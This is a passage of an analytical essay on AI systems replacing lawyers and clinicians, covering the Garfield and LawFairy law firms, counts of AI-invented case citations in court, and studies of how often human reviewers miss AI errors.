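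The researchers also asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 results that had lost to a human's. These experts found most of them acceptable but weaker, or even better than the human's. They rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that could have done serious harm, for example by recommending fraud. These figures cover every occupation, from nursing to retail, so the share of dangerous errors in legal documents could be higher or lower.

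GDPval also estimates how long review takes. On average, the professionals needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. Experts preferred GPT-5's work to the human's 39.0% of the time. If a professional reviewed each GPT-5 result and redid the task whenever the result fell short, the work would go only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. If every review took 109 minutes, even a model that always beat the human would make the work at most 404/109 ≈ 3.7 times as fast. Without any review, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professionals, though that figure ignores the consequences of its mistakes. Most of the potential time saving therefore depends on not having a professional read each document.

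## Legal services already run by software

When the law firm Garfield opened in England in 2025, its founder, the litigator Philip Young, checked everything its software produced. In The Geek in Review's *Philip Young of Garfield AI* (2025), he said this would not be realistic in the longer term. He planned to check samples instead, concentrating on claims the debtor disputes.

The law firm Garfield uses software to recover business debts of up to £10,000. The SRA announced on 6 May 2025 that it had authorised Garfield, as San Miguel reported in *Authorising the Algorithm* (2025). In February 2026 the SRA authorised LawFairy, whose software works out which immigration routes a person qualifies for. Garfield combines fixed rules with language models, while LawFairy reaches legal conclusions using fixed rules alone.

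### From an invoice to the court

Young and his co-founder, the physicist Daniel Long, explain the design in the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*. Young gives more detail in an episode of the firm's own podcast, Litigating AI's *Introducing Garfield AI*. A supplier with an unpaid £1,000 invoice would go through these steps:

1. The supplier uploads the invoice or imports it from accounting software, along with the written contract if there is one. Language models pick out details such as the parties, dates and amounts.
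2. The software shows the supplier what it has extracted, such as the company number it took to be the supplier's own, and the supplier corrects any mistakes.
3. Ordinary code checks whether this is a valid small claim. The amount must be no more than £10,000, and the time limit for suing must not have passed (normally six years, or 12 if the contract is a deed). The software also works out the interest rate and checks the public register of companies for signs that the debtor is insolvent.
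4. The supplier chooses between a polite reminder for £2 and a formal letter before action for £7.50, the prices given in Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The software drafts the letter and sends it once the supplier approves.
5. If the debtor still doesn't pay, the software drafts the claim form and the particulars of claim, which set out the facts behind the debt. After the supplier approves and pays for them, it sends them to the court over a direct data link.
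6. If the debtor ignores the claim, the software prepares a request for judgment. If the debtor admits the debt but asks for time, it helps the supplier respond. If the debtor defends the claim, it guides the supplier through mediation and prepares a bundle of documents and a short written argument for the hearing.

Fixed rules determine which steps are available and whether the claim can go ahead. Language models read the papers, interpret what the supplier types and write some of the text, although Young says many small-claims documents follow templates. Code applies the time limit, so a model cannot allow a claim for a debt that is too old just because the supplier insists it is still valid.

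A model can still give the code a wrong fact. Suppose the debt fell due on 04/03/2020, which in England means 4 March. If a model read the date in the American order, as 3 April, the code would accept a claim made on 20 March 2026, even though the six years had run out. The supplier might catch the error at the second step, but would have to notice one wrong date on a screen of details without knowing that the claim depended on it.

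Long says the team spends most of its time on testing, partly by using a language model to simulate users who may or may not have a valid debt. This is an easy way to explore the different paths through the process. But simulated users did much better than real ones in the Oxford medical trial, and a real supplier may not think to mention that the customer complained about the work.

### What the regulator requires

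The SRA set out its terms when it announced the authorisation. The system cannot propose case law, which the regulator considers a high-risk area for language models, and it takes no step without the client's approval. The firm had to supervise claims more closely during the launch phase. Named solicitors are accountable for the firm's standards and responsible for everything the system produces. The firm must also carry the minimum insurance required of every regulated law firm.

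Young says the authorisation took eight months and that he now reports to the regulator every quarter. By his account, the SRA required the software only to perform like a reasonably competent human. This is a sensible standard, given that experienced lawyers produced unreliable first drafts 43% of the time in the LegalBenchmarks.ai study. However, nobody has published a comparison showing that Garfield meets it.

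These terms leave room for software to replace professional judgment. A client who approves a letter can confirm the facts but usually can't judge the law, so if Young stopped reading the letters, no professional would be judging those cases. Utah's agreement with Doctronic specified how many prescriptions physicians had to review before the checks could be relaxed, but the SRA's announcement gives no such number.

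In practice, Garfield still seems to use language models to assist lawyers rather than replace them. Young told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that a lawyer checks every document a language model writes before the firm issues it. He also said that the lawyer rarely changes anything, and that the human reviewer "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". That could be true if reviewers introduce mistakes into sound drafts. But the lawyer could also be making few changes because they have stopped reading carefully, and Young didn't say how many changes were made or how many errors were missed.

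### Six hundred claims and one trial

Clients have started more than 600 claims on the platform, and it has recovered £500,000 for them, according to figures the Law Society Gazette attributes to the firm. That averages about £830 per claim started. The law firm Slaughter and May describes the £500,000 as "recovered or resolved", which is less precise because a claim can be resolved for less than the full debt.

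That average is weak evidence of how well the service works. The published figures don't separate debts paid after a letter from court judgments, or give the number of claims that failed, were withdrawn or are still open. They also leave out how often the software wrongly accepted or rejected a claim, and how much of the money would have arrived after an ordinary reminder. In Young's best example, a client spent four minutes on the platform and received £7,000 within weeks of a £7.50 letter. This shows that a letter can work, but any formal letter may be enough to make a debtor pay.

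Most debtors never challenge the documents. Young estimates that debtors defend 2–5% of small claims. At that rate, even if all 600 claims had reached court, only 12 to 30 would have been defended, and many debtors paid before then. When a debtor pays or ignores the papers, a mistake in the interest may go unnoticed, and the debtor, who isn't Garfield's client, bears the cost.

One defended case reached a hearing. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human-resources consultant, was owed £7,000 by a hospitality business. Slaughter and May report that Garfield's software generated the letter before claim, prepared the claim and the response to the defence and counterclaim, drafted four witness statements and assembled the trial bundle. Garfield hired a junior barrister, Dominic Li, shortly before the trial. Lawyers Weekly's *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* dates the hearing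 at Wandsworth County Court to 14 May 2026. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026), the hearing lasted three hours, with barristers on both sides, and the court found for Taquidir and dismissed the counterclaim.

Taquidir paid Garfield about £400 plus outside costs for a contested claim. According to The Lawyer Portal (2026), a traditional lawyer usually charges around £2,500 for the claim form and particulars alone when the other side disputes the debt.

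The result is reasonable evidence that the software can prepare a disputed case well enough for a barrister to win it, but not that the software could have won alone. The outcome depended on whether the parties had made an oral agreement and what its terms were, and Li called the advocacy "a fundamentally human exercise". The judgment is unreported, so outsiders cannot see what the judge thought of the documents, and a company is more likely to publicise its first win than its first loss.

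### Immigration rules as decision paths

LawFairy's customers pay £149 and answer questions about their circumstances. The program then follows coded decision paths and produces a report listing the routes they qualify for, the reasoning, and the evidence they need. Its rules cover over 70 routes, and a language model helps only with the interface, as Rose explains in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (2026).

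Raj Panasar, the founder, told Legal Futures that the system needs no ongoing supervision because he had tested it thousands of times with help from immigration lawyers. For the eligibility report, LawFairy is therefore closer to fully replacing a lawyer than Garfield is. But the report is only the first part of the job, and the firm does not plan to give legal advice itself. It refers customers who want advice to a panel of 12 law firms and a few consultant solicitors.

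The first consumer case to end successfully, which Rose reported in November 2026, involved both the software and a solicitor. A Swiss man learned that his immigration adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. LawFairy's assessment identified the right one. A solicitor then found further unresolved issues, corrected the application and secured approval in September. The software avoided a mistake that a professional had made, which supports comparing it with the help people actually get. But choosing the right category did not settle the case, because the solicitor still found other issues to resolve.

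Sebastian Jenks, the firm's head of commercial, told Thomas that many immigration cases depend on objective criteria. Others depend on whether officials believe the applicant, or whether refusal would interfere too much with family life. The system flags these for a human. Flagging them correctly depends on the third premise of the argument for substitution, that the machine can tell which cases fall outside its competence. One completed case cannot show how reliably LawFairy does this. The service is still at an early stage, although *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* (Rose, 2026) reports that the British government has already cited it as an example of AI that improves access to justice.

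### Whether fixed rules can give wrong answers

| | Garfield | LawFairy |
|---|---|---|
| Likely errors | Misread documents, faulty wording, faulty rules | Faulty or missing rules, wrong answers from the user |
| Upkeep | Edit the rules, and retest when the language model changes | Edit the rules |
| Coverage | One kind of claim, but invoices and contracts in any wording | Over 70 routes, but only facts that the questions ask for |
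| Explanation | Clear for the rule checks, less so for how a model read a document | Each outcome traces back to a rule |

Panasar says in Artificial Lawyer's *LawFairy ‘Technology-Only Law Firm’ Gets Regulatory Approval* that the system carries "no hallucination risk". That is correct for its legal conclusions, because a program that applies stored rules cannot make up rules, but it can still reach a wrong conclusion.

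The programmer may translate the law wrongly, as nearly happened with the rule on abandoned babies in the British Nationality Act program. The coded rules may also omit an exception or a discretion that applies to the facts. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association group on AI, raised this risk with Thomas. In that case the program would give an unqualified answer, with a full explanation, from the rules it has.

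Some inputs need judgment before any rule can apply. Whether a worker qualifies for a skilled-worker visa depends partly on which official occupation code fits the job. Choosing the code can be difficult because jobs with the same title may involve different work. Once somebody has chosen it, checking the salary against the threshold is arithmetic. LawFairy offers a search tool to help with the choice, but if the user picks the wrong code, the result will be wrong even though every later step is correct.

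A program's rules also go out of date, and immigration rules change often. If the government raises a salary threshold from £40,000 to £42,000, and 50 of the next 1,000 applicants earn an amount between the two, the program will wrongly pass all 50 on the salary test until someone edits it. A language model that made random mistakes in 3% of cases would give wrong results to about 30 of the same 1,000 applicants.

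Once somebody finds the mistake in a fixed rule, the programmer can correct it with one edit, search the records for the people it affected and write to them. Doing the same for the 30 scattered errors would require rereading all 1,000 cases. Fixed rules are therefore easier to correct than language models, but this helps only if the firm keeps looking for errors, which conflicts with the idea that the system needs no supervision.

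Tests of a fixed program are only as reassuring as the share of its decision paths they cover, even if there are thousands of them. Repeating a test that the program has already passed reveals nothing new, because its answer doesn't vary as a language model's can.

Garfield's hybrid design has all these weaknesses, and its model can also misread documents. But it can handle a contract that nobody anticipated, and the supplier doesn't have to translate the contract into answers on a form. This suits debt claims, where most of the facts are already in documents. LawFairy's design suits a field with detailed published criteria and customers who know their own circumstances. The firms' published results don't allow a comparison of their error rates.

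### Invented cases in court documents

Judges have a much lower opinion of language models used with fewer restrictions. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, typically citations of cases that don't exist. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

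The database held 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that analysed a download of it. Of the American decisions, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

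A case can be included even if the court punished no one. Vaquill found a professional sanction recorded in 116 of the 587 cases with lawyers. Among cases with a financial penalty or an award of costs, the median amount was $3,000.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn (2025) examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and identified 129 firms and public bodies behind the filings. Half were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, had more than 1,000 lawyers. Of the 34 cases that named the AI tool, 18 involved some version of ChatGPT, but others involved products sold specifically to lawyers.

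Pfefferkorn notes that small and solo practices dominate the American profession, so they would account for most of the cases even if their lawyers were as careful as those at large firms. They may also have fewer colleagues to check their work. Large firms have since had failures too. *‘Shocked it has taken them so long’* (Cox, 2026) names Sullivan & Cromwell and Pinsent Masons, and Slaughter and May report that Pinsent Masons referred itself to the SRA after misleading the High Court with results from an AI search.

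The SRA received 42 reports of possible misuse of AI between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026). The SRA's notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), states that solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepare it.

### Why a count is not an error rate

Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI, so an error rate for those filings can't be calculated. In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, Clio, which sells software to law firms, instead uses a total of roughly 200 million court filings. Dividing the 1,492 American decisions by that total gives about one decision per 134,000 filings.

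Clio notes that some invented citations go unnoticed and that most filings may not have involved AI at all. It is plausible that only 1% of the filings did and that courts caught one bad filing in ten. In that case there would be 14,920 bad filings among two million AI-assisted ones, or one in 134, which is about a thousand times the rate calculated without these assumptions.

The count varies by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database listed 1,058 American cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had attached warnings to 889 and 797 decisions, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The rapid growth could come from wider use of AI or from judges checking citations more often, and it could happen even if models invent less than they used to.

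Researchers can calculate a hallucination rate from controlled tests because they know how many questions they asked. In one test cited by UNC Law Library, Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that legal research tools hallucinated on 17–33% of queries despite looking up real sources. Those products are now old, and the test didn't measure how often false citations reach court documents, since a lawyer may catch them first.

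This is weak evidence about standard forms. A lawyer writing a legal argument needs supporting cases, which could be anywhere in centuries of decisions, and a model that can't find a suitable case may invent a convincing one. A debt claim needs hardly any outside material. The parties, dates and amount come from the invoice and the contract, and a fixed rule determines the statutory interest. The SRA barred Garfield from proposing case law, the task behind most of the entries in Charlotin's database.

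Errors in forms are likely to be copying errors, such as the wrong company details that appeared in every AI draft on one LegalBenchmarks.ai task. Charlotin's database would rarely record these, because a judge has no reason to write a decision about a mistyped company number, and many debt claims end without a judge examining them. The small number of standard forms in the database therefore doesn't prove that software fills them in correctly.

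### Whether lawyers have lost the work

Pranav Srivastava, a partner at the Indian firm Phoenix Legal, expects law firms to lose some of their routine work, which is a steady source of billable hours. He told Thomas that some clients will use AI tools directly instead of going to a law firm. Young, by contrast, expects cheaper procedure to make more disputes worth pursuing and create work for lawyers on both sides. Both men have a stake in the outcome, and neither offered employment figures.

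Garfield's record is tiny, but it fits Young's view slightly better. Young estimates that between £6 billion and more than £23 billion in small debts goes uncollected in England each year, and Garfield has recovered £500,000, less than a ten-thousandth of the lower figure. The winner of a small claim generally can't recover legal costs, so many suppliers who used Garfield would otherwise have written off the debt or sued without a lawyer. In those cases Garfield took no work from paralegals, and Taquidir's claim created work for two barristers. But Young also says that a sizeable share of Garfield's users are law firms, some of them pursuing debts for clients. At those firms, the software may well be doing what a junior employee used to do.

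Official counts of paralegals and junior lawyers would be weak evidence on this question by themselves. Firms also hire fewer juniors when the economy slows or when they send work abroad, and a paralegal who used to draft claims and now checks them still counts as one job. A survey of tasks would be more informative than a count of jobs, particularly if it recorded who, if anyone, used to do the work.

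The newest of these firms, Conclusive Legal, launched in November 2026. It offers litigation and document reviews at fixed prices and describes itself as AI-powered but "human first", according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026).

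## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Most proposals for using language models in medicine and law have a professional approve the output. Physicians reviewed every renewal in Utah's published results, and a lawyer reads each document that Garfield's language models write. AHRQ, the American government's agency for healthcare quality, warns that this arrangement relies on people to review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

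Suppose 2% of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch 60% of those errors. Of 1,000 drafts, 20 have a serious error, reviewers catch 12, and 8 get through. If reviewers caught 90%, only 2 would get through. The catch rate therefore matters as much as the model's error rate, but it is much harder to measure. Utah's 91% agreement rate, for example, doesn't show how many bad renewals the physicians missed.

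### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Some of the best evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic network. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined an early version of its AI Consult tool in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. When a clinician pressed a button, GPT-4o responded to the notes with several paragraphs about possible diagnoses, tests, treatments and gaps in the history. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 consultations at 16 clinics between July and September 2024. The researchers analysed a random sample of 1,469 in which the clinician had asked for the most detailed feedback.

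Penda recruited 30 Kenyan physicians to judge the records. They attended a half-day workshop and scored practice cases, and the researchers compared their scores with agreed answers. The physicians then read the clinician's first notes, the model's advice and the final notes. They counted advice as potentially harmful if, for example, it gave a wrong diagnosis, suggested an unsuitable drug or left out a dangerous possibility. In most cases only one physician made that judgment.

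They found potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations, or 7.8%, and considered 37 of these major safety concerns. The clinician seemed to follow the advice fully in 25 of the 115 and partly in 42, or 58% in total. (Sivanathan and colleagues give 59% because they added two rounded percentages.) The clinicians reviewing the model's advice therefore seem to have stopped the potentially harmful recommendations in fewer than half of these consultations.

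Penda's own quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for these cases and found no patients who were harmed. That is reassuring, but the team could find only harm that reached Penda's records. Even if those records were complete, finding no harm among 67 patients would be compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 4.4%.

The 58% probably overstates how often the model misled clinicians. When the researchers reviewed the major cases, they found that many were matters of judgment. Most involved an omission, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. A clinician who then changed nothing would count as having followed harmful advice.

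The researchers conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on the tool's harmful advice than on its helpful advice, but inaction may also explain this result. The physicians saw a safety problem in the clinician's first notes in 547 consultations, and the tool led the clinician to remove or reduce the risk in only 118 of them (22%). Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all consultations. A clinician who ignored the tool completely would leave its harmful endorsements unchallenged and miss its helpful corrections, which would produce the same pattern.

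Clinicians also had trouble using good advice in the later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues. Experts who reviewed red alerts from the trial considered 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, but thought the clinician's decision was unjustified in 72% of cases. In most of those cases, the clinician had followed the advice only partly or not at all.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Experiments can show how advice affects clinicians' decisions better than records of real consultations can, because researchers can choose which advice is wrong and who receives it. The records can't show what a clinician would have done without the advice.

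*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

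The gap was probably about twice as large on the three flawed cases alone, since the doctors' average also includes three cases with sound advice. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so some avoided the errors because they never saw the advice. But no group worked without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the good advice that one group didn't get, rather than damage from the bad advice.

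Other experiments suggest that wrong AI advice can make reviewers perform worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals did significantly worse with wrong AI advice than with no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found an even larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

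| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists erred more than half the time. This is a clear case of automation bias, because the radiologists could see the image and could usually rate such images correctly. The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work, since the researchers designed the first ten cases to win the radiologists' trust.

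Some of this bias may apply to any advice, whether it comes from a machine or a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether or not it had the AI label. A junior doctor checking a consultant's opinion may therefore have a similar problem.

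Citations let reviewers check the source, but they may not solve the problem of missed errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer and its sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. This time the system's errors were its own, not planted. In 48 decisions, the doctor had started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one.

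Doctors kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the sources supported the system's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the doctors judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, so those who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Still, the result suggests that citations, which should help reviewers, can make them less careful.

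All of these experiments tested health professionals. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing invented citations that they had not checked, so some legal reviewers do miss errors, but these cases don't show what share they miss. The research on judges is more encouraging. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of studies in which judges received computer-generated risk assessments, found no evidence that judges relied on the assessments too much. In one study, the recommendations influenced judges less over time.

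Judges may be a poor guide to how lawyers would review drafts, though. A judge can disregard a risk score without extra work, but a lawyer who rejects a clause has to write another one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

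### When errors become rare

Half of the recommendations in the Pakistani trial's test group were wrong, as were nearly a third of the later mammogram suggestions. A service with a 2% error rate would give its reviewers 49 sound drafts for every bad one, and rare errors can be easier to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

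Reading a contract is a different task from searching an image, so those percentages don't apply to it. The next table uses invented catch rates to show how the earlier example would change if reviewers became less watchful.

| Serious errors in 1,000 drafts | Share caught | Errors that get through | Errors that would get through at 60% caught | Drafts read for each error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
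| 20 | 60% | 8 | 8 | 83 |
| 10 | 40% | 6 | 4 | 250 |
| 5 | 20% | 4 | 2 | 1,000 |

From the first row to the last, the software's errors fall by three quarters, but the number that reach clients falls by only half. If the catch rate had already fallen to 20% in the second row, eight errors would still reach clients, and they would not have benefited from the better software at all. The last column shows why a firm would be tempted to stop paying for review. Having a lawyer read 1,000 drafts to find one error is expensive, and the lawyer will probably be bored.

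Reviewers can also introduce errors into sound drafts. If they did so seriously in one sound draft in 500, they would add about two serious errors per 1,000 drafts. That hardly matters in the first row, where they remove 12. In the last row they remove only one, so clients would be safer without them. Philip Young suspects that Garfield's reviewer may be more of a risk than a benefit. Even if he is wrong today, he could become right as the software improves.

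A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited by Medical Economics, found that doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone. This may be because people, especially highly trained experts, tend to override a machine's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. The counsellors in Meehl's collection who departed from a formula had a similar problem.

### Whether reviewers lose their own skill

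People who only check a machine's work may gradually get worse at doing the work themselves, and then at spotting the machine's mistakes. If this lowered the catch rate in the first row from 60% to 50%, ten errors would get through instead of eight.

The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The study compared only procedures done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the AI and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

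That is a large drop for experienced doctors in so short a time. But the study wasn't randomised, and the two periods involved different patients. Critics also noted that the centres performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, so doctors may have missed growths because they were busier. The study is a good reason to worry about loss of skill, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the drop.

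A randomised trial at the University of Minnesota found the opposite effect over three hours. Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz recruited about 100 law students in their second or third year, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes their four tasks:

1. The students had up to 75 minutes to summarise a legal rule from five sources. It concerned restrictions attached to personal property, a subject chosen to be unfamiliar. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other worked without AI.
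2. Both groups answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources.
3. Both groups had up to an hour to write a memo applying the rule to new facts, again without AI.
4. Both groups used Gemini to revise their memos in 20 minutes.

Students who used AI at the start wrote summaries that were 50–70% better and later wrote better memos without AI. Their comprehension of the law did not suffer, although the researchers had predicted that it would. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says the advantage on the memos disappears once the researchers control for the quality of the first summary. He concludes that AI had helped the students understand the rule.

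Students could consult their own summaries while writing the memo, so those who had used AI may have written better memos because they had better notes. The trial shows that AI did no immediate harm, but it doesn't prove that the students had become better at legal reasoning.

The final task is closer to reviewing a machine's draft. Gemini's revisions often improved weak memos but made some strong ones worse. Schwarcz suspects that the students were tired and short of time, and so accepted small wording changes that made their analysis less precise. They missed the harm even though they had written the memos themselves within the past hour or so. A lawyer checking dozens of debt claims a day would know each one much less well.

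The Polish and Minnesota results may differ because the studies measured different things. The doctors spent months using AI for a visual skill they already had, and may have come to rely on the highlights. The students used AI once to learn something new, with instructions to check its answer against the sources. Routine review is more like the Polish case, since the same professional sees the same kind of output for months. Schwarcz says there are still no data on AI's long-term effects on lawyers' skills, and he bans his first-year students from using it.

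### Ways to catch more errors

Training and explanations look inadequate on their own. The Pakistani doctors had just completed 20 hours of training on AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem.

Targeted flags are more promising. Penda replaced its paragraphs of advice with the green, yellow and red signals, which Korom and colleagues developed with clinicians so that the tool would interrupt only when necessary. In the earlier safety study, clinicians changed their notes in 38% of consultations. In the later trial, they at least partly followed the advice after 77% of the red alerts that experts reviewed. Red alerts concern more serious problems, which probably explains some of the difference, and neither study compared the two versions directly.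 UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* also warns that the 16% fall in diagnostic errors with the signals may be inflated, partly because the clinics' error rates were unusually high to begin with.

Penda's flags point out the clinician's mistakes. Flagging the model's mistakes is harder, because the software has to detect them first, and ChatGPT Health's confidence was almost as high when it was wrong as when it was right. Flags can also mislead. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research in which incorrect prompts from detection software caused readers to miss cancers they had spotted without it.

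A service could instead have reviewers reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's. Chanda and colleagues' doctors did this, and still abandoned their correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where the system was wrong. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also cited in *AI Consilium*, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. Deciding first also loses most of the time the software was supposed to save, because the professional has to do the whole job.

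Making drafts easier to check and correct costs less. For the unpaid invoice, the software could show the due date beside the contract line it came from and let the reviewer correct the date with one click. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that this would help, though it tested data labelling rather than legal or medical review.

A second reader helps most if the two readers miss different errors. If each catches 60% and their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so about three of the 20 errors get through instead of the eight that one reader would miss. But suppose half of the errors are obvious and each reader catches 90% of them, while the other half are subtle and each catches 30%. Each reader still catches 60% overall, but about five errors now get through, nearly all of them subtle. The second reader should also not see the first one's verdict, because wrong advice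 affected doctors even when it was labeled as coming from a human.

A service could measure its catch rate by planting test errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. A law firm could put 100 drafts with known errors among 5,000 real ones and remove the test drafts before anything went to a client. If reviewers caught 60, the true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably lie between 50% and 70%. The test drafts might also keep reviewers more watchful by making errors more common. If 0.5% of the real drafts contained errors, adding the test drafts would raise the share to about 2.5%.

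However, the planted errors would have to resemble the software's real ones, because reviewers who easily spot a misspelled company name may overlook a due date that is wrong by a month.

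## Conditions for letting software replace the professional

Professional review protects patients and clients less than it seems to when reviewers overlook many of a model's mistakes. Software that acts without a professional lacks even that protection, so it needs other safeguards. Nine conditions could provide them. Regulators in Utah and England already require several, and researchers have proposed others.

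### A narrow task with listed exclusions

Before the software handles any cases, its operator should list those it may decide and those it must refuse. Testers then know what to test, and the list limits the damage if they miss something. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy takes a sensible approach, being less willing to allow a pilot the worse a wrong answer would be and the harder it would be to undo. For debt recovery, the operator might let the software handle undisputed business debts of up to £10,000 but have it refuse any where the customer has complained about the work.

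Testers can check whether the software stays within its limits by submitting cases just outside them and counting how many it refuses. This is more reliable than waiting for such cases to turn up, because few may do so. Nolla Health's acne pilot may advance only if the software never misses a blocking rule across hundreds of cases. If one patient in 20 meets a blocking rule, 300 cases would test those rules only about 15 times. Software that misses 18% of such patients would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 15 right (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

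Exclusions also require the software to recognise the cases it should refuse. A patient who doesn't know she is pregnant will not trigger a rule about pregnancy. The problem is worse in triage, because software that must refuse emergencies has to do triage to find them. Narrowing the task therefore works better for prescription renewals and debt claims than for triage. The most useful exclusions in triage are based on facts that patients can usually report, such as age or recent chemotherapy.

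### An active search for danger signs

The software should ask about every danger sign relevant to the patient's complaint, and never assume a sign is absent because the patient hasn't mentioned it. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test on 4,249 medical decisions in which 76.6% of the errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. A service can use its transcripts to count how often the software got an answer to each required question before giving advice.

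More questions also bring more false alarms. Suppose a headache protocol has ten danger questions, and a patient with an ordinary headache has an independent 3% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each. Then 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26% of these patients would wrongly answer "yes" at least once. Keeping only the most informative questions would help, but a question that looks unimportant on its own can matter in combination with another, as with fever and recent chemotherapy.

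### A stated cost ratio

An operator should choose and publish a cost ratio instead of accepting the model's default. Testers can then use Yamin and colleagues' method, which infers a model's ratio from its answers, to check that the software matches the published ratio.

Yamin and colleagues point out that no ratio is right for everyone. A crowded city hospital, a remote clinic, an anxious parent and a public insurer could reasonably want different ones. Services therefore have good reason to publish different ratios, but not to keep them secret. An insurer saves money on every referral the software doesn't make, while patients bear the risk of a missed emergency, so the insurer should not set the ratio alone.

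### Escalation to someone who is available

Passing a case to a human helps only if the human answers in time. Suppose a renewal service gets 1,000 requests a day and escalates 280 of them, the same share as in Utah's first results. If each takes a physician ten minutes, that is 47 hours of work a day, enough to fill the shifts of nearly six physicians. With four on duty, the backlog would grow by almost 90 patients a day.

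The company would then have a strong incentive to escalate fewer cases, particularly if it charges only $4 a renewal, the price given in Mondaq's *The chatbot will see you now*. Utah's AI office says it writes agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating less. That is hard to achieve, since a company that pays its own physicians saves money on every case they don't see.

Regulators can check availability by sending unannounced test requests at night and on weekends, and by looking at the longest waits as well as the average. The condition is hardest to meet in places with few doctors, which may also be where the software would help most. Remote doctors can fill part of the gap. Where no doctor is available even remotely, the service should accept only requests that can safely wait.

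### Tests with incomplete and misleading histories

Real callers leave things out and get things wrong, so test participants should too. Sivanathan and colleagues cite experiments in which models accepted invented clinical details and built on them in 50–82% of cases. In another experiment, a plausible falsehood lowered accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. A test of debt software could include a client who forgets to mention that the customer returned half the goods.

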